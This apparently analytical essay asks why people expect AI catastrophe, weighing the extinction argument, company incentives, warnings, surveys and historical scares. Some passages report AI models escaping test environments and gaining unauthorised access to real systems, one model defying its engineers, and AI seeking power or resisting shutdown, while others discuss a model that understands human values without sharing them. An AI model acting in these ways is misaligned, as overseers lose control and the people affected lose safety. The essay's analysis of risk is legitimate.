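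Missed forecasts don't seem to explain Hinton's fear of AI, although one of his own famously failed. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he now thinks he was wrong by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. He describes being frightened by what AI has become able to do, and treats the radiologist forecast as an ordinary error of timing.

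### The argument and its weak points

The best-known recent version of the case for catastrophe is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded. Their title is far more confident than Christiano or Hinton, but the core of the argument is similar:

1. AI systems may come to exceed people across most intellectual work.
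2. Their goals may not match ours.
3. Competition discourages the companies that build them from being cautious.
4. Humans may then permanently lose control.

For years, the usual objection to the first premise was that such systems were too far off to worry about. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect many versions of this objection, some of which put superintelligence hundreds or thousands of years away. They side firmly with those who worry about AI risk, and reply that making AI safe might take even longer than building it.

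Recent progress has made that objection much weaker. A better one is that AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while running a factory or winning a war gives no such clear feedback. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) adds that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong. But some of them were too cautious. AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected. These objections are good reasons to doubt anyone who gives a precise date, but they don't refute the first premise, which is only that AI may overtake us.

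The second premise is more open to dispute, because today's models learn from human writing and so may understand human values, and perhaps share them, better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Hinton answers that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things" (quoted in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards a model for giving answers people like, whatever goals it has. A model could understand human values well without sharing them, as a con artist does.

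Grba doubted that a program with a fixed goal would make domination its purpose. Hinton thinks it could seek power without that purpose, because gaining power and avoiding being switched off would help it with almost any other goal. His argument is plausible for a system that pursues its goal without limit, but future AI may not be like that. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, suggests that current training methods may naturally produce more restrained systems, or that restrained systems may be more useful because unrestrained ones behave unpredictably.

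One objection to the third premise is that no company profits from human extinction and that companies can cooperate. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one.

An invented example shows why they may not agree. Two companies compete for a market worth 100. They split it equally if both are careful or both race, but if only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 6% if one races and 10% if both do. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 500.

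| Company A's choice | A's expected result if B is careful | A's expected result if B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be careful | 50 − 2% × 500 = 40 | 20 − 6% × 500 = −10 |
| Race | 80 − 6% × 500 = 50 | 50 − 10% × 500 = 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets a better result by racing. B is in the same position, so both race and end up with 0, when they could have had 40 each by being careful.

The trap disappears if the companies care enough about the catastrophe. In the example, racing gains a company 30 and adds four percentage points of risk, so a company that counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than 750 would be careful even if its rival raced. Human extinction ought to count as a far larger loss. People who expect it and keep building must therefore think their own work adds very little to the risk, or even reduces it because they are more careful than whoever would replace them. Companies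 that each believe they are more careful than the others can't all be right.

The risk of theft makes cooperation even harder. Christiano says the companies' security is so weak that if they slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms while they fix their security, which he thinks could take 6 to 12 months.

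The incidents of 2026 seem to support the fourth premise. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI incident. Ball was unimpressed, because telling that story required no inside knowledge.

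The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, argues that the OpenAI model was never out of control. Staff had turned off some of the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and they could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. She is right that this was very different from a takeover. But if the third premise is true, we would also expect poor security from companies in a hurry, and a model that defied its engineers' instructions is some evidence for the second premise.

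An off switch also helps only if people notice the problem in time and the system can't stop them from using it. Hinton compares humans supervising a much more intelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". The comparison leaves out some of our advantages, since people build the AI and can test many copies of it first. According to an interview by Reed, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. The premise concerns future systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites an international safety report from the same year, which concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

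### How the same argument leads to different numbers

Small disagreements about each premise can lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 56% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of losing control at 0.56⁴, or about 10%. That chance falls to about 1% if they give each premise 32%, and rises to about 66% if they give each 90%.

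Real estimates vary even more. Axios reports that Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the catalogue of sceptics' arguments, has put the probability of doom at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Both know the arguments well, so the arguments alone can't explain who expects a catastrophe. Temperament or professional background may affect how convincing each premise seems.

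Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Ball similarly thought that Hubinger's estimate had no basis. They are right that nobody can calculate the number from past cases, but a researcher deciding whether to keep building AI still has to judge the risk.

Someone can also reject the second and fourth premises and still expect a catastrophe. Bales describes a "polycrisis", in which AI causes many separate harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, lost wages and concentrated wealth, and these worsen one another until civilisation can't recover. He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

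Bales's scenario could support the last step of the broken-promise explanation, because it starts from harms that people who feel cheated by AI already complain about. These people could come to expect a collapse without believing that machines will take over. But the public warnings of 2026 were mostly about superintelligence, and a person would have to work out several ways the harms interact to reach Bales's conclusion on their own.

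### Whether companies advertise danger

Some critics think AI companies spread these fears because fear is good for business. Criti-hype is criticism or warning that accepts, and so advertises, a company's claims about its product's power. Because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, many people took Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

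Krugman thinks companies wanted their forecasts of job losses to impress investors and scare other businesses into adopting AI before their competitors did. That explains forecasts of job losses much better than warnings of extinction, because an employer might well buy software that can replace half the staff, but a product that might kill its buyers is harder to sell.

A wish to influence regulation would better explain warnings about extinction. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and critics of the industry have accused AI companies of using fear to get rules that favour established firms, 404 Media reports. Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported policies that slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage, according to Ma. He is describing his own company's record, but the policies are public, so people can check his claim.

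Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, saying that the industry itself has imposed the extinction story on the public. The history doesn't fit this very well. As he acknowledges, Bostrom published a book about the danger in 2014, years before chatbots became a business, and Yudkowsky's LessWrong users had been worrying about it even earlier. The companies didn't invent the story, though they may have spread it, and some of their founders clearly believed it.

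Evidence about the speakers' motives is mostly indirect. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, so he would gain little from making Anthropic look powerful, though he did become famous. He also denied that the fears were a marketing stunt. The Washington Times (2026) quotes his claim that executives often tone down their language in the press but "express fear privately". If so, their public statements understate their fears, but we have only his word for those conversations.

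Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling its future product seems unlikely to impress investors, though he still works there and could benefit if it did. Ball has little patience with either man's claims but thinks both acted in good faith.

Executives' warnings about jobs are a better test of whether fear works as a sales technique. Amodei and Altman both softened theirs as their companies prepared to sell shares, when they had a strong reason to continue if such warnings still raised money. Krugman thinks the two men had realised too late that the warnings were causing a backlash. The change suggests that fear was a poor sales technique by 2026, but it doesn't rule out that people had used it as one earlier.

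A warning can also advertise a product, even if the speaker only meant to warn. In 2023, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* pointed out that Elon Musk gained publicity from warning of an AI apocalypse, but acknowledged that he might believe it.

### Why one warning spread and others did not

Warnings can explain the public's fear only if people hear them. Coxon's warning was not the first. Jan Leike made a very similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and his post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his warning had about a million views. Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September.

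Since the messages were so similar, something else must explain most of the difference. Lichtenberg mainly suggests that Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. Majorities opposed them for the first time in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in one poll were worried about higher electricity prices. On this view, resentment of AI companies made people pay attention to a warning they might otherwise have ignored.

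Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for what happens when people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it, so others hear it more often too. This can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones. A cascade can start more or less by accident, so the huge audience for Coxon's posts isn't necessarily evidence of how convincing they were.

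It is hard to choose between these explanations with only a handful of resignations to compare. Hubinger's support also made Coxon's posts more newsworthy, because a serving head of alignment science had agreed they were correct. View counts don't show how many people believed the posts, since people also look at posts they think are ridiculous.

The polls give only limited support to the idea that public fear follows the warnings. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes extinction as a major topic in 2023 that faded as people began using AI for work, school and children's parties. The dip in public concern at the end of 2024 fits that account, but concern had recovered by spring 2026, months before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have caused the recovery.

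Ordinary news coverage may have given people more promises than warnings. A Reuters Institute study of the British press, cited in New Lines Magazine, found that more than half of the articles about AI focused on new industry products. The study predates the coverage of 2026 and measured what newspapers printed rather than what readers came to believe.

The evidence on films is weaker. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, says warnings like Coxon's tap into "our very primal fears", and Ball thinks the industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. Both suggestions are reasonable, but neither measures how much films change people's estimates of the risk. Amodei says people "instinctively understand" that the risks are real. If he is right, warnings may confirm a fear people already have.

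### Two experiments with arguments and forecasts

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 measured how far a direct argument could change people's minds. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the case for expecting extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as the one about models trained on human data. The audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same survey before and after the event.

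*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Most didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

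| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern fits the idea that arguments matter, since they had the largest effect on people who had heard least about them. The experts' result is weak evidence, because 20% of them is two people. Every other group in the table had a positive average change, but nobody knows whether the changes lasted, because the second survey took place straight after the event.

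The study also had no comparison group, so some people may have raised their estimates simply because they had just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker and a sympathetic audience. Soares, whose case was being tested, co-wrote the study. People who attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more interested in the subject than most people, and perhaps more worried.

Before the talk, people with little familiarity with the subject gave estimates about as high as those of people who knew it well. Something other than detailed knowledge of the argument must have led the newcomers to such high estimates, perhaps news, films, distrust of companies or the anxieties that made them buy a ticket. This is a problem for the simplest version of the rival explanation, that people expect catastrophe because they have followed the reasoning. But there were only 16 newcomers,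 all of whom chose to attend, so drawing conclusions about the wider public would be risky.

A larger experiment suggests that a forecast alone changes very little. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned each person to read either no forecast or one in which experts expected AI to be capable of replacing many kinds of workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

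The forecasts barely changed people's views on when jobs would disappear, and didn't increase support for retraining or a universal basic income, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Overall, people who read a forecast were modestly more worried about technological unemployment than those who didn't, but when each date was analyzed separately, only the group given 2060 was significantly more worried. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have seemed more believable.

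With about 600 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. It also asked about jobs, which people can think about from experience, whereas few people have a settled opinion about extinction. And in early 2024 a forecast of 2026 was easier to dismiss than it would be after two years of rapid progress. Still, the result counts against the idea that people panic whenever an expert gives them an alarming date. If credibility explains why 2060 had the strongest effect, then the effect of a warning should depend heavily on who gives it and what people think of them.

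### "Even they admit it" and "they're selling something"

Distrust of AI companies can make their warnings either more or less convincing. Sanders told his followers that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. Lawyers call such an admission a statement against interest, and people usually find it persuasive because the speaker seems to have nothing to gain from it. Someone who suspects the companies of using fear as marketing discounts the same warning.

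Suppose two people distrust AI companies, and each puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Then an executive says that AI could kill everyone.

- Anna thinks companies hide bad news. She reckons an executive would say this 30% of the time if the danger were real, and 3% of the time if it weren't. Her new estimate should be (5% × 30%) ÷ (5% × 30% + 95% × 3%), or about 34%.
- Ben thinks companies exaggerate their power to raise money. He reckons an executive would say it 60% of the time whether or not the danger were real, so the warning tells him nothing and he stays at 5%.

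A poll that asked only whether people trusted AI companies would put Anna and Ben in the same group, and might find little connection between distrust and fear. A better poll would ask what people don't trust the companies to do. Researchers could also attribute the same warning to a chief executive, an employee who has just resigned or a professor with no ties to the industry, and see how its effect depends on the kind of distrust. Coxon's resignation should affect someone like Ben more than anything Amodei says, because Ben has less reason to think Coxon is selling something.

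The public may also take a probability more seriously than the insider who gave it. Axios notes that people at an AI company can say 10% when they mean that they are extremely uncertain about a new technology. The public compares that figure with the risks they accept from planes and medicines, and nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. People can find the figure alarming without having been disappointed by AI, but those who already think the company takes risks that fall on others have even less reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

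A warning can also reveal a broken promise about safety. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading AI companies, and shortly before Coxon resigned it said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. A customer who believed this and then learned from Hubinger that the company had no plan for superintelligence could reasonably feel misled. A chatbot that fails to save anyone time makes AI look weak, but this broken promise is itself evidence of danger, because it gives the customer a direct reason to think AI is more dangerous than the company had suggested.

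## Expectations formed around earlier technologies

AI's promises, disappointments and warnings have all reached the public within a few years, which makes it hard to tell how each has affected expectations. These effects are easier to separate for older technologies. If a gap between promise and performance is necessary for people to expect catastrophe, they should never have expected one from a technology that hadn't disappointed them. If such a gap is sufficient, they should have expected catastrophe from every technology that badly disappointed them. Bombers, nuclear weapons, nuclear power, the Y2K computer bug and the internet provide a rough test, although other cases could reasonably be chosen.

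### Bombers between the world wars

After the First World War, many European politicians and writers expected the next war to destroy civilisation. The most famous statement of this fear is *A Fear for the Future* (Baldwin, 1932), a speech to the House of Commons. Stanley Baldwin, who had twice been Britain's prime minister, said that "the bomber will always get through", that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more than any other force to cause this.

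In Palladium, Landau-Taylor quotes two more members of parliament who made claims similar to Baldwin's that year, though he wrongly calls one of them, Clement Attlee, the prime minister. According to the Wairarapa Age, a New Zealand newspaper, Winston Churchill accepted in March 1933 that air power might end either war or civilisation, but complained that Baldwin had caused alarm without offering a solution.

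Nobody knows how many ordinary people shared the fear, because modern opinion polling didn't reach Britain until 1937. The later fame of Baldwin's speech is weak evidence of how common the fear was. Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019) reports that British newspapers searched from the 1930s seldom quoted the line about the bomber. One magazine did print the speech beside photographs of anti-gas schools and air-raid exercises.

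Aircraft were getting faster and carrying heavier loads, much as enthusiasts had hoped, so disappointment with them doesn't explain the fear. Baldwin said he had heard distinguished airmen wish that nobody had ever learned to fly, presumably because they knew how well bombers worked.

A much broader promise had failed, though. Landau-Taylor argues that the First World War destroyed many people's picture of the world, because they had thought humanity was leaving such wars behind. But the war also showed them what industrial weapons could do, which would have frightened even someone who had never believed in progress.

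In 1936 a member of parliament asked Baldwin, by then prime minister again, whether better defences had proved him wrong. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Baldwin spoke of valuable progress but wouldn't say whether he had changed his mind. The following year British planners estimated that a 60-day air attack would kill 600,000 people. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War. Baldwin was right that many bombers would get through, but he greatly overestimated the damage they would do to civilisation.

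### Nuclear weapons

The evidence on nuclear weapons is much better, because pollsters asked Americans about 200 times between 1944 and the late 1970s whether they expected another world war. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, used news coverage to predict the results of 160 polls from 1947 to 1963. Earlier researchers had measured this coverage by scoring each day's front page of the New York Times for hostile and conciliatory behaviour by the West and the Soviet bloc.

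The length of time a question covered explained 70% of the variation in the results. Adding the news scores and the effects of the Korean War raised this to 90%. More people expected a world war after two months of hostile news, and fewer did after the Soviet bloc had been conciliatory for about four months. One poll was under way in November 1950 when China entered the Korean War. In that poll, 37% of people interviewed from 24 to 27 November expected a world war within two years, compared with 58% of those interviewed over the next five days.

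Mueller also tested whether a bad economy made people expect war, and found that neither the unemployment rate nor its change over the previous year had a noticeable effect. People who were pessimistic about war were often pessimistic about the economy too, but the share who expected war changed with events that affected the danger of war.

A world war needn't end civilisation, but most Americans thought the next one would be nuclear. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the share who thought so had been between 63% and 79% since 1946. The share who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s.

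Fear of nuclear war rose and fell several times. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* gives Gallup's results for the 1980s, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Say Nuclear War Likely This Century* covers a 2017 poll.

| Date | What people expected | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24–27 November 1950 | World war within ten years | 73% | Mueller |
| 28 November–2 December 1950 | World war within ten years | 82% | Mueller |
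| Spring 1976 | World war within ten years | 43% | Mueller |
| End of 1983 | At least a 50% chance of world war within ten years | 52% | *Diminished Expectations* |
| 1989 | At least a 50% chance of world war within ten years | 29% | *Diminished Expectations* |
| 2017 | Nuclear war likely by 2100 (likely voters) | 57% | Rasmussen Reports |

The wording changed too much for the whole table to show a trend, but the fall between 1983 and 1989 is clear. It came as relations between the United States and the Soviet Union improved.

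Nuclear weapons worked as their designers intended, so the closest thing to a promise gap was the failed hope of protection from them. In the early 1950s, 68% of Americans thought the military could prevent heavy damage from an atomic attack, but by the 1980s people no longer believed this. If that disappointment had made them expect war, their estimates of its probability should have risen. Fiske reports that in 1954 the average person put the chance of another world war at about even. In two local surveys published in 1983, respondents put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at an average of one in three in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago. Losing faith in protection seems to have changed how bad people thought a nuclear war would be, but not how likely they thought it was.

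Most people rarely worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it, much like those who tell pollsters that AI may end humanity. But a few may have saved less because of it. In surveys from 1990, *Diminished Expectations* found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving, although the fear may not have been the cause.

### Nuclear power

One of the most famous broken promises about nuclear power dates from 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great famines and much longer lives, as medicine overcame disease and explained ageing. Amodei and Hassabis now make similar predictions about AI, apart from the one about electricity.

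*Too Cheap to Meter*, by the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examines what Strauss meant. The historian found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the claim, made by defenders of the industry, that he was talking about fusion, a different and still experimental source of power. Strauss said he was making a personal prediction, and the electricity industry rejected it. The president of one power company called it "a myth", and a former commissioner later said that nobody had taken it very seriously. The promise clearly failed, but probably few people had been counting on it.

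Opposition to nuclear power grew before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In Harris polls from the mid-1970s, supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one, according to the research institute Resources for the Future. By October 1978 the ratio had fallen to two to one, and people opposed having a plant in their own community by 56% to 35%.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Supporters of building more nuclear plants had outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points, but their lead fell to one point before recovering to 12 by January 1980. When Gallup asked whether operations should be cut back until stricter rules were in place, 40% said yes in 1976, 66% after the accident, 55% in 1980, and 66% again after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

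In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa (2001) counts broken promises among the causes of public opposition. He blames past accidents, growing mistrust of institutions, and the industry's misleading claims about safety, cheap electricity and waste. His polls show when opinion changed, but not which causes mattered. He also seems to have been unsure about the timing. In 2001 he wrote that Chernobyl had crystallised the opposition, but IEEE Spectrum reports him saying that Chernobyl had little effect and that much of the change coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. If the weapons build-up was behind the change, people may have transferred their fear of nuclear weapons to power stations, for reasons unrelated to the price of electricity.

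In polls after Three Mile Island, consistent majorities accused the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, of hiding the danger from the public. Yet 30% of Americans called nuclear plants "not so safe", only two points more than six months earlier. People can evidently conclude that a company lied to them without coming to see its technology as much more dangerous.

People mostly feared accidents and waste from nuclear power, which could be terrible for a region but wouldn't end civilisation. The fear also didn't keep growing. Forty years after the Three Mile Island accident, Gallup (2019) found 49% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy and 49% opposed.

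By 2026, more Americans opposed a local data centre for AI (71%) than a local nuclear plant (53%), according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never been above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

A data centre can't melt down, so opponents must have reasons other than fear of a disaster on the site. Half of them mentioned heavy use of resources such as water and energy, others mentioned traffic, pollution or higher bills, and a smaller share objected to AI itself. In Gallup (2026), 67% of women and 38% of men opposed a local nuclear plant, whereas Gallup found majorities against data centres in every major group. Local opposition is therefore a poor guide to how many people expect a catastrophe from AI.

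### The Y2K bug

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might mistake 2000 for 1900. Forecasts ranged from billing errors to "The End of The World As We Know It". In an early Gallup poll, *Most Americans Calm And Collected*, one in five people expected major problems in their own lives, and a few were reportedly building bunkers.

The Y2K bug frightened people because so much depended on computers, not because computers had let them down before. The environmental scientist Meadows thought the scare revealed a simmering distrust of the whole industrial system, but she based this on how worried the engineers and executives were, which is little evidence of what everyone else felt.

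Gallup (1999) followed the public's expectations for a year.

| Answer | December 1998 | March 1999 | August 1999 | December 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had heard a great deal about the bug | 39% | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| Expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| Expected economic breakdown or catastrophe | 4% | – | 2% | 1% |
| Had stockpiled or would stockpile food and water | 26% | 39% | 36% | 42% |

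People became less afraid as they heard more, probably because much of the news was about repairs. This is an exception to the idea that repeating a warning makes it more convincing. Stockpiling became more popular even as fear fell, presumably because tins of food are cheap and keep for years. Someone can stockpile food without believing that anything terrible will happen, so it isn't good evidence that people expected a catastrophe. The share who mentioned food also depended on how Gallup asked, and was only 20% when people had to name their own precautions instead of hearing a list.

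Almost nothing serious went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about why. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the United States had averted a crisis and that the estimated $100 billion it spent was necessary. The Conversation puts the worldwide cost at around $300 billion and also defends the work.

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence is that Italy had hardly any trouble, even though its official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and the country repaired only critical systems. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened with few problems. Quiggin had a reputation to defend because he was a sceptic before the event, and the committee had one to defend too.

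The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. This explanation is plausible for poor countries but not for Italy. The Senate committee adds that countries that started late could copy repairs from those that started early, and that some just set their clocks back. These shortcuts may well have helped, but they suggest that a cheaper response would have worked elsewhere.

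According to the committee's own figures, experts in early 1999 expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machines to fail. By the end of the year, tests suggested 0.001%, at least 2,000 times fewer. Still, Quiggin accepts that a few critical systems needed repairing in advance, so the two sides disagree mainly about the rest. The danger seems to have been greatly exaggerated in most places, though it was real in some.

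Quiggin also explains why organisations overspent. A manager who paid for repairs could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while one who waited would be blamed if something did. AI companies racing their rivals have the opposite incentive.

Public opinion about Y2K has reversed. On 2 January 2000, CBS News found that 63% of Americans credited the repairs, while 32% thought the problems had never been serious. When YouGov asked people aged 30 and over in January 2024, 68% called Y2K an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, and only 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed effectively. The questions differ, but not enough to explain such a large change. When prevention works, people have no disaster to remember, so they can come to believe there was never any danger.

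### The internet and social media

In 1999 the Pew Research Center found that Americans were optimistic about the coming century, partly because of technology. The internet was supposed to make people better informed and more connected. Much of that happened, but trust in technology companies fell sharply after 2015, and opinions of social media are now negative almost as often as they are positive.

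Social media is the case that most closely resembles the start of the broken-promise chain. People heard a promise, many felt disappointed, and they came to distrust the companies. They also came to see social media as harmful, especially to children and to politics. But the chain stopped there. Pollsters who ask about the causes of human extinction don't seem to include social media, and no large movement has formed around the idea that it will kill everyone.

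Some of the same companies now sell AI, and many of the same people distrust them. But stories about AI include human extinction, which stories about photo-sharing apps do not.

### What the five cases have in common

The table below counts a promise gap only if the technology itself fell short of what its promoters had said.

| | Many people expected catastrophe | Few people expected catastrophe |
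| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise gap | None of the five | Nuclear power, the internet and social media |
| No promise gap | Interwar bombing, nuclear weapons | Y2K |

Broken promises are neither necessary nor sufficient to make people expect catastrophe. Nuclear power and social media fell short of what was promised, but few of the people they disappointed came to expect the end of civilisation. People did expect it from bombers and nuclear weapons, which had not fallen short of what was promised.

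A gap could still make the expectation more likely. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it causes many cases. Five cases are far too few to detect such an influence, and many more would be hard to find, because few technologies have made large numbers of people expect the end of civilisation.

Counting the broader promise of progress, which two world wars had broken, would also move the bombers and nuclear weapons to the top row. But that promise was broken for everyone, whichever technology they were thinking about, so it can't explain why people in the 1980s expected nuclear weapons, but not nuclear power stations, to end civilisation.

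Destructive power explains the table better. Bombers and nuclear weapons had already killed large numbers of people, and it was easy to imagine them killing many more. A faulty payroll program or a social network doesn't bring mass death to mind. AI doesn't fit neatly into either group, because people can imagine it killing everyone but have never seen it do anything close to that. The expectation of catastrophe therefore depends more on arguments and stories than it did with the bomb.

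### Landau-Taylor's life cycle

Landau-Taylor offers an explanation that doesn't require disappointed customers. In his April 2026 essay, he argues that popular fears of technological apocalypse have followed much the same course since the First World War:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions.
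3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats.
4. After twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe, most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

The fear of overpopulation is a good example. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* warned in 1968 of mass starvation in the 1970s. Food became more plentiful instead, and the public gradually stopped worrying.

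Nuclear weapons fit this pattern badly. In 1983, nearly forty years after Hiroshima, half of Americans still thought a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not. In 2017 a majority of likely voters expected a nuclear war by the end of the century, and in YouGov's 2025 poll on human extinction, nuclear war ranked well above AI. Public interest did fade for a while. *From Activism to Apathy* describes how American campaigning against nuclear weapons gave way to indifference between 1963 and 1980. But the fear came back when relations with the Soviet Union got worse, as we would expect from Mueller's results.

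The early 1980s also cast some doubt on the idea that vivid stories create the fear. According to Powell, Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982. The television film *The Day After* and the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, did not reach the public until 1983.

Landau-Taylor could reply that explosions, fallout and nuclear winter were three separate apocalyptic fears, and that each faded within thirty years. That would preserve the pattern but make it very hard to test, since any fear that lasted longer could be divided into shorter ones.

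He also dates the first popular technological apocalypse too late, to just after the First World War. H.G. Wells published *The War in the Air*, a novel in which bombing brings down civilisation, in 1908. The idea was therefore available before the disappointment of the war, although one novel isn't a mass movement and doesn't refute his argument.

His treatment of nuclear winter is more misleading. He says that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere much faster than the models predicted. Yu, Toon and colleagues did find in 2019 that the smoke's lifetime was 40% shorter than in a standard model. But the theory of nuclear winter requires soot to rise and stay up, and they found that it did both. Sunlight heated the soot and lifted it from 12 to 23 kilometres, and satellites could detect the smoke for more than eight months.

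Specialists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated in 2018 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would have little lasting effect on the world's climate. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Landau-Taylor is right that nuclear winter is uncertain, but it is too early to call it a false alarm.

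He is right that mainstream climate science doesn't predict an uninhabitable planet. But he calls the effects of several degrees of warming "moderate problems", which is much milder than the scientific assessments. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that risks in all five of its broad categories would become very high at or below 4.5 °C of warming.

### What past false alarms can show

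In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, James Lewis uses past false alarms more bluntly than Landau-Taylor does. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including earlier ones about famine, overpopulation and oil shortages.

One of Lewis's examples is a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. He counts it as a false alarm because Covid-19 killed seven million. That is roughly the official count of reported deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer to the truth than he suggests. Lewis also says that nuclear war was a real threat to human existence, so at least one of the great technological fears was reasonable.

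Even a perfect record of false alarms would be weaker evidence than it sounds. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in n trials:

chance next time = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

After ten false alarms, the chance that the eleventh is real would be 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%. That isn't far below Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. This calculation assumes we start with no idea how often such alarms are real, so 8% may well be too high. But anyone who argues for a much lower figure needs a reason beyond the past false alarms, such as a flaw in the argument about AI.

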